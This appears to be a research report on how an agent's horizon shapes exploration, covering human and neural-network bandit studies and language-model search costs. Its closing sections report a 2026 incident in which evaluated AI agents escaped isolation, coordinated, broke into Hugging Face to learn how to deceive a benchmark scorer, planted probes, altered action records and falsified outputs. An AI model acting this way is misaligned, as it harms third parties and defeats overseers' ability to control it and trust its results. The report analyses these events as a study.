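On their first free choice, the students picked the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices to make. In those games they picked it half the time even when it had averaged 8 points less so far. If we take the observed averages at face value, they were giving up 8 points for information and needed to gain an extra 1.6 points on each of the five later choices to make up the loss. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 valued information more in the longer games.

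The students' choices also became more random in the longer games, which an optimal player's would not. They also seemed to value information more than an optimal player would, perhaps because they were curious or because they overestimated how useful it would be. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports the same increases in information seeking and randomness in a later experiment with this task.

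A longer horizon doesn't have this effect on every learner. When researchers adapted the task for rats, the rats sought less information in the longer games.

### When a longer life makes learning worthwhile

Lange and Sprekeler (first released in 2020, published in 2022) studied how lifetime affects artificial agents. They used the bandit from this report's first example, in which a safe arm gives a reward of 0 and an unknown arm has an average reward $\mu$ that is usually negative. They varied the spread of $\mu$ across lives, $\sigma_p$, and the noise in each reward, $\sigma_l$.

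After $n$ pulls with an average reward of $\bar r$, the agent's best estimate of $\mu$ is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{-1/\sigma_p^2+n\,\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+n/\sigma_l^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the agent's initial expectation, −1, and what it has observed. The observations get more weight as $n$ grows and less when the rewards are noisier. The agent keeps the arm if $\hat\mu$ is above zero. The best number of pulls is the $n$ that maximises the expected return, calculated with the formula from the first example. The table gives the result for $\sigma_p = 1$.

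| Noise in each reward ($\sigma_l$) | Shortest life in which trying the arm pays | Best number of pulls in 100 steps | In 1,000 steps | In a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 41 | 2 | 10 | About 330 |
| 2 | 164 | 0 | 17 | About 660 |

With noise, the best number of pulls grows roughly with the square root of the agent's lifetime, so pulls make up a smaller share of a longer-lived agent's steps.

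The last row also shows why exploration starts abruptly as the agent's lifetime grows. When the noise is 2, an agent that lives for 163 steps should never try the unknown arm, but one that lives for 164 should try it four times. A single pull would change the agent's choice only if the reward were above 4, which happens about 1% of the time. After four pulls, an average above 1 is enough, which happens about 8% of the time. With 164 steps, one pull loses 0.68 on average and two lose 0.42, while four gain 0.02.

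Lange and Sprekeler identify two reasons not to learn. If the spread is small, the unknown arm is almost never better, so there is little to discover. If the noise is large, the arm may well be better, but the agent can't find out soon enough to benefit. In the second case, a longer life alone can make exploration worthwhile.

Their calculation assumes that the agent fixes the number of pulls in advance. An agent that could give up as soon as the first results looked bad would do better, so the exact figures in the table apply only to this simple kind of plan.

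### Networks that learn not to explore

To see if trained agents behave this way, Lange and Sprekeler trained 400 neural networks with different combinations of spread and noise. Each network had a memory and received its last action, its last reward and the time as inputs. Training covered 30,000 lives, with a new unknown arm in each.

To measure exploration directly, the researchers gave the trained networks an unknown arm that always had an average reward of −1 and counted how often the networks pulled it. The safe arm was always better, so each of these pulls was either exploration or a mistake. Some networks explored before settling on an arm, while others took the safe arm from the start. The border between the two behaviours was close to the theoretical one, and it moved as predicted when the lifetime changed. Networks with longer lives learned to explore under conditions where those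 with shorter lives did not.

Near the border, however, chance also mattered. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for lives of 100 steps, in conditions where exploring was slightly better than not exploring. The networks differed only in their random starting points, but one group never tried the unknown arm and the other explored by widely varying amounts. Training usually improves a network by small changes, and near the border a little exploration can be worse than none. Once a network has stopped exploring, training may therefore never reach the larger amount of exploration that would work better. Away from the border, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

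So a designer who tests one trained agent and sees no exploration can't be sure that a second agent, trained the same way for the same task, won't explore.

Lange and Sprekeler trained these networks on task reward plus a bonus for varied actions. They reduced the bonus almost to zero during training, and they report that this reduction was important for the training to work. The final behaviour is still mostly task-relative, since many networks ended up not exploring at all. But the researchers had to encourage varied behaviour first to get agents that explored only when it increased their task reward.

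### A maze with three prizes

Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether lifetime has the same effect in a task with many steps. Their agents moved around a 6-by-6 maze that contained three prizes. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium prize could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during an agent's life. The agents could not see the prizes. Each time an agent reached one, it collected the reward and returned to its starting corner, so it could use what it had learned to collect the same prize again.

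Agents trained for short lives walked back and forth to the small, safe prize. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium prize, and those trained for even longer lives searched for the largest. The paper illustrates these strategies with lives of 10, 20 and 50 steps.

The agents reached satiation. Once an agent had found the largest prize, it stopped searching and took a shorter route there every time. Near the end of its life, when it no longer had time for that trip, it went to the small prize instead.

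The agents adjusted much less well when their lifetimes changed after training. When all of them had 100 steps, the ones trained for the shortest lifetimes still went only to the small prize, although they now had ample time to look for a better one. In general, an agent's reward per step fell as the difference between its training and test lifetimes grew.

An agent that learned to explore because its training tasks were long may keep exploring when it is later given a short task. A designer who wants to control exploration through the horizon may therefore have to set the horizon during training.

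Lange and Sprekeler discuss a drawback of short training horizons for robots that have to adapt quickly in the real world, partly to avoid physical damage. Training for a short horizon encourages fast adaptation, but it also biases the robots toward fixed habits, and they may explore too little to find the best way of doing the task.

### Why a higher score doesn't prove more exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), discussed in the previous section, also varied how long information stays useful. After each round of a three-armed bandit, there was a fixed chance that all the arms would change. They set this chance so that the arms lasted 1, 3, 10 or 30 rounds on average. They did the same with a small grid in which the agent had to find a goal without falling into a hole.

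In most training runs, a reward also counted for only 0.9 as much with each round of delay. Together with the chance that the arms change, this discount makes the agents' effective horizon much shorter than the arms' average life. Scores in the table run from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect knowledge.

| Average rounds before a change | Effective horizon in rounds | Agent's bandit score | Thompson sampling's bandit score | Agent's grid score |
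|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The rising bandit scores don't show that the agents explored more, because the scores would rise even if exploration stayed the same. Suppose an agent tries each of the three arms once and then stays with an arm that scores 0.8. With the same three exploratory pulls, its overall score is 0.56 if the arms last exactly 10 rounds and 0.72 if they last 30.

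The results for Thompson sampling show the same problem. Its score rises from −0.07 to 0.61, even though the method doesn't factor in how long the arms will last. Part of the agent's improvement must likewise come from having longer to use what it learned, and we can't tell from the scores how much, if any, comes from exploring more.

The experiments on memory are also hard to interpret. When the researchers cut the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens (the small units of text it processes) to 32, its bandit score fell from 0.70 to −0.05. In the grid, cutting memory to 256 tokens was enough to lower the score from 0.67 to 0.12. An agent that forgets what it has found can't benefit from exploring, but it would score badly whether or not it explored, so the low scores don't show whether it did.

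Rentschler and Roberts offer more direct evidence from one grid, where they recorded the squares the agent visited in ten trials. In the first three rounds, the agent spent 85% of its time on two squares, one of them the start, and from the eighth round on it spent 73% of its time there. It reached the goal more often later, so it did learn something. But these figures don't show the pattern Rentschler and Roberts describe, in which the agent explored widely at first and later narrowed to paths toward the goal.

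Agents scored lower on the grid when they valued only the current round, which suggests that a longer planning horizon helps when finding a goal takes several steps. Yet an agent with no reason to plan beyond the current round scored well above random choice. In some trials, the ordinary agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as a task-relative agent might.

### Do longer lives call for built-in curiosity?

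In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested many reward functions to find which one a designer should give an agent to make it as successful as possible. They measured success, which they called fitness, by how much food the agent ate during its life. The agent learned from its rewards, which could be for things other than eating.

In their first experiment, an agent had to find two boxes, open them and quickly eat the food inside. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions in two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but food appeared only in the second half of their lives.

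In both conditions, the best reward function also rewarded opening boxes. In the longer life, this made the agent practise opening them for 10,000 steps while there was nothing to eat. When food appeared, the agent already knew how to open boxes, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening them leads to food.

The longer life also had a long period without food, so the experiment doesn't show how the best reward depends on lifetime alone. If anything, the reward for opening boxes was smaller in the longer life, where opening a box raised the hungry agent's reward by only 0.04, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 in the shorter life. Too strong a preference for opening boxes was also harmful. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more often than under the best one but spent too little time eating.

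Singh and colleagues argue that built-in rewards like these make up for an agent's limitations, including a short life. A simple reward for eating would be enough for an agent that could learn for long enough in an unchanging world, using a method sure to find the best behaviour eventually. A longer life makes information more valuable, but it also gives the agent more time to learn from the task itself, so a separate reward for seeking information can become less necessary.

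Their second experiment shows what can happen when a limited agent has no curiosity reward. The agent, a bird that lived for 10,000 steps, had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It could see the worm only when it was in the same square, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers let the agent combine a reward for eating with a reward for actions it had not taken recently.

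| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The best combination weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating. The curiosity reward also had to last for the agent's whole life, because the worm kept moving.

The experiment is weaker evidence for adding curiosity rewards than it looks, because the agent that was rewarded only for eating was a poor planner. It assumed that what it could see at any moment was all it needed to know, so it expected worms to reappear where it had found them before. It also never considered that looking somewhere might improve its later decisions. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same reward would remember which corridors it had checked and search the others. The experiment shows that a designer of a limited agent may have good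 reason to add curiosity, but it doesn't show that the task itself requires it.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that, as with opening boxes, it can help to reward an agent directly for other things that are useful only as a means to fitness. Its agents lived for 75,000 steps, and their fitness depended only on eating. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function penalised thirst, though only a narrow range of penalties worked well.

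### Lifetimes that are too similar to compare

The best evidence that exploration grows with the horizon comes from Wilson's students and from Lange and Sprekeler's networks, because both experiments measured the agents' choices and not just their success. None of the four groups tested an open-ended task. The students had two machines, the bandit agents had two or three arms, and the maze had only 16 possible locations for its larger prizes. An agent in the maze has nothing useful left to discover once it has found the largest prize, so we can infer little from the end of its search about an agent that has to run a company.

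The ranges of lifetimes are also too narrow to show how exploration grows. According to the earlier theorems and examples, lengthening a life from 100 to 10,000 steps should roughly double exploration in a bandit with a few noisy arms. Exploration should increase tenfold when there is an unlimited supply of arms with qualities between 0 and 1, and a hundredfold when the agent can profitably test a new switch at every step. These patterns would be easy to tell apart in an experiment with those two lifetimes.

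But when the maze agents' lives lengthen from 10 to 50 steps, the same three rules predict increases by factors of about 1.7, 2.2 and 5. The first two would be hard to distinguish in noisy data, and the rules aren't very accurate for such short lives. Wilson's students had only one or six choices, so their results can't show whether the value they placed on information would have levelled off or kept rising with sixty choices.

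A better test would vary the lifetime and the supply of useful discoveries separately, and count how often the agent explores. If exploration levelled off when the supply was fixed but kept growing when it was unlimited, that would be evidence that the task itself can keep an agent exploring. These experiments can show how much agents explore, but none of them tested which rules agents would break to learn more.

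## Language-model agents: when they stop looking, and what they have done to find out

Language-model agents gather information by searching the web, opening files and running code. Researchers can assign a penalty to each of these actions and check whether an agent stops once the next one is no longer worthwhile.

### Putting a price on a look-up

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In their simplest task, a variant of Weitzman's boxes, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box, which ends the game, or first check whether a box contains the prize. Each check multiplies its final winnings by a factor $\gamma$.

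Suppose the first box has a 50% chance of containing the prize and the other two have 25% each. Choosing the first box at once wins 0.5 on average. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent that checks until it is certain wins 0.855 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, no plan that starts with a check wins more than 0.3, so the agent should choose at once.

Ding and colleagues compared the model's moves in 100 games with a rule that chooses a box once its probability exceeds $\gamma$ and otherwise checks the most likely one.

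| What the model had | Agreement with the rule | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, with written reasoning switched off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and written reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |

The rule, as the paper words it, sometimes calls for too much checking. With the probabilities above and a $\gamma$ of 0.55, following it means checking a box and winning about 0.43 on average, while choosing at once wins 0.5. Average winnings are therefore a better measure than agreement with the rule, but both show the same large improvement. The 23% is little evidence of the model's judgement, since a model without the probabilities can't know which box to check. The two rows in which it had them are more informative, because they show that it could work out when to stop, but only when it reasoned in writing first.

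In the second task, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could look up documents once before answering each one. Doing so multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6% of the time from memory alone and 57.8% of the time when it always looked up documents. At a factor of 0.5, a look-up gives an expected reward of about 0.29, so the model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above about 29%.

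Looking up every question and looking up none earned almost the same reward, 0.213 and 0.226, so any real gain had to come from knowing when to look. The model looked up 97.7% of the questions without written reasoning and 61.4% with it. With reasoning it earned 0.283, but it responded only weakly to the price of a lookup. Its stated confidence also differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, so it was a poor judge of what it already knew. When Ding and colleagues corrected these estimates and gave them to the model, its reward rose only slightly, to 0.293.

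### A habit of testing first

The third task comes closest to testing task-relative exploration, because Ding and colleagues trained the model with a reward that was reduced for gathering information and included no bonus for learning. The model had to write a program to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test any of three features of the format, or guess the format and run the program to see what happened. Each test and each run multiplied the final reward by its own factor.

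The file's name gave some indication of its format. The most likely option for each feature was right about 67% of the time, so a guess at all three was right about 30% of the time. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.64 and each run multiplies it by 0.8. An agent that does all three tests and then runs its program earns 0.21. An agent that runs a guess first, and does the tests only if the guess fails, earns about 0.36 on average, provided it can tell that the guess failed. If the factors are 0.8 for a test and 0.41 for a run, testing first still earns 0.21, but guessing first earns only about 0.18.

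After training, the model never ran its program before testing, whichever of the two carried the smaller penalty. Its tests per task fell from 2.67 to 2.13, and its reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259. A second model, trained with estimates of the format probabilities in its instructions, sometimes ran its program first and earned 0.268.

The fixed habit therefore lost little reward in this task. But it means a designer can penalize an agent for gathering information throughout its training and still get one that follows a routine instead of weighing the penalty. Raising the penalty later might do little to reduce its searching, much as the maze agents trained for short lives kept going to the small prize when they had more time.

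Other systems have similar routines. Ding and colleagues mention that ChatGPT's Deep Research mode always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and that SWE-agent, a programming agent, starts by reading the existing code. Both do this regardless of how much information they already have about the request.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

An agent may also keep searching when there is nothing to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 1,188 questions. About half had no answer, such as "Who won the 2030 football World Cup?", and the correct response to these was to decline to answer or ask for missing details.

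When the models could make up to ten searches, they answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 55.5% without searching. But the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility doesn't apply here, because the models often misread their evidence. Only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that the question had no answer. The models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant evidence suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer.

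Xie and colleagues also tested one model, o4-mini, with search limits from zero to 19. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first search. Accuracy peaked at a limit of about seven and then levelled off, while the model became steadily worse at declining unanswerable questions.

The researchers calculated a weighted token count per correct response by adding up the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of those it read, and 500 for each search. With searching, this count doubled on average, from 382 to 765. More reasoning didn't help o4-mini stop sooner. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the count, from 517 to 1,492, and overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%.

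This is weaker evidence of open-ended curiosity than it looks. The researchers used the cost to score the results, not to reward the models, so the models had little reason to stop. The models may also have done some of the searching because they misunderstood the task. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that declining was an acceptable response, those models declined 60.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. A model searching out of curiosity would have had no reason to change its behaviour when told this.

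### Agents that stop too soon

In bandit tasks, language models often make the opposite mistake. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a tendency to stick with whichever arm has done best so far. In that study, models were trained on bandits either by imitating an expert algorithm or by being rewarded for their choices. Both methods improved average performance but also encouraged the models to pursue short-term reward in ways that could hurt them in a longer game. Like Rothschild's shop, such a model may settle on the wrong arm, but it does so out of habit, even when further testing would be worthwhile.

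*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that, in a game with four arms whose payoffs changed, language models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. Stopping exploration early is particularly risky when payoffs change. Models that reasoned before choosing were generally more likely to try an arm because they knew little about it, which improved their results, but they almost never did this in the game with changing payoffs.

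The study also used a shorter game with two arms. The games also differ in their number of arms and in whether the arms change, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the horizon the way the one-or-six-choices task did for people.

Designers can also directly train a model to decide when to stop. In *CaRT* (2025), a language model gathers information for a task such as a medical diagnosis, and after each piece it chooses whether to continue or give its final answer. The training aims to balance accuracy against the resources that continuing would use.

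### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the tests above, an agent that searched too much wasted some effort or gave a wrong answer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to get information.

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

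The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without some of its usual safeguards.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to inspect the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked, so they could deceive it.

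They were mistaken about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

But the value of information depends on what an agent believes. Suppose an accepted flag earns 1, and an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the scorer will reject its flag. Submitting the flag is worth 0.1, so learning how to make the scorer accept it is worth up to 0.9. An agent that could solve the task honestly 80% of the time would gain at most 0.2 from the same knowledge. Many of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, so they had no honest alternative, like the agent in the casino that had to commit to an arm before its first pull.

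The instructions also gave the agents little reason to hold back. Each agent was told that it would fail if it used any other approach, but an agent with an impossible task expects to fail anyway, so it loses nothing by trying one.

### An agent that decided not to look

One agent's written reasoning closely resembles the calculation a task-relative agent should make. It had prepared a probe that would run when the scorer checked its work. The probe would give the other agents information about the scorer, and might also help get a result accepted. Shortly before submitting, the agent deleted the probe after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own task in more than 20%.

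This agent stopped looking because the risk to its score was too high. In the reasoning that METR quotes, it considers only whether the probe would help or hurt its result, and doesn't mention that the probe was forbidden. If the risk had been 1%, the same reasoning would have favoured keeping the probe. An agent can therefore stop searching when further search would no longer improve its expected task return, and still show no restraint.

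Other agents ran similar experiments that hurt their performance on their own tasks. Some believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But they could not benefit from the results, which would arrive only after their runs had ended. One called its experiment altruistic and noted that it would not see the outcome. These experiments make sense only if the agents cared about the group's success or were following a habit of helping.

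The incident doesn't show whether the agents would have stopped searching on their own. One coordinating agent had others look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that ran the tests, although it judged a connection unlikely. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to stop pursuing it. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

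### Explaining the break-in

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded instead that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that understanding the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials.

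OpenAI's later report describes the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. With the report, the company published a plan to strengthen its security and incident response.

METR found that the agents recognised the break-in as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. If the agents' stated reasons are accurate, the break-in was a failure of restraint, because they gave more weight to the information than to the harm of getting it. The break-in also fits the weak form of the relocation claim, since a search without any reward for curiosity spread to another company's systems while remaining directed at the task.

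The faulty test helps explain why the information seemed so valuable. In METR's view, impossible tasks lead agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them budgets for several days of work, and failed to keep them apart. The break-in might not have happened if the tasks had been solvable and the barriers had worked. But these faults don't explain why agents that recognised the attack as unethical took part anyway.

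Training may be part of that explanation. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training runs since May. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR also noticed that the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could read both. METR suspects they may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. This evidence is suggestive, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

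### How much the incident can prove

An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motive. A model may write a plausible reason that has little to do with what caused its action, and a group of agents may repeat a reason that one of them supplied. METR also had to rely on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The agents had deliberately falsified outputs in at least 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

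We also can't tell from the incident how often agents break rules to get information. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 that attacked were a few per cent of them at most. But among 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Neither figure applies to an agent working alone on a task it can solve. The agents also recruited and instructed one another, so their decisions weren't independent. The Decoder mentions 44 other incidents that METR documented across several developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, but we can't calculate a rate from these without also knowing how many times agents ran without an incident.

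Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could repeat the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and truthfully tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. They should then lose interest in the scorer and submit their flags if they wanted the information for its value to the task, but might continue if they were following a habit of probing and helping one another. Giving other agents only solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones contributed to the behavior. METR could not have tested the main model this way, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
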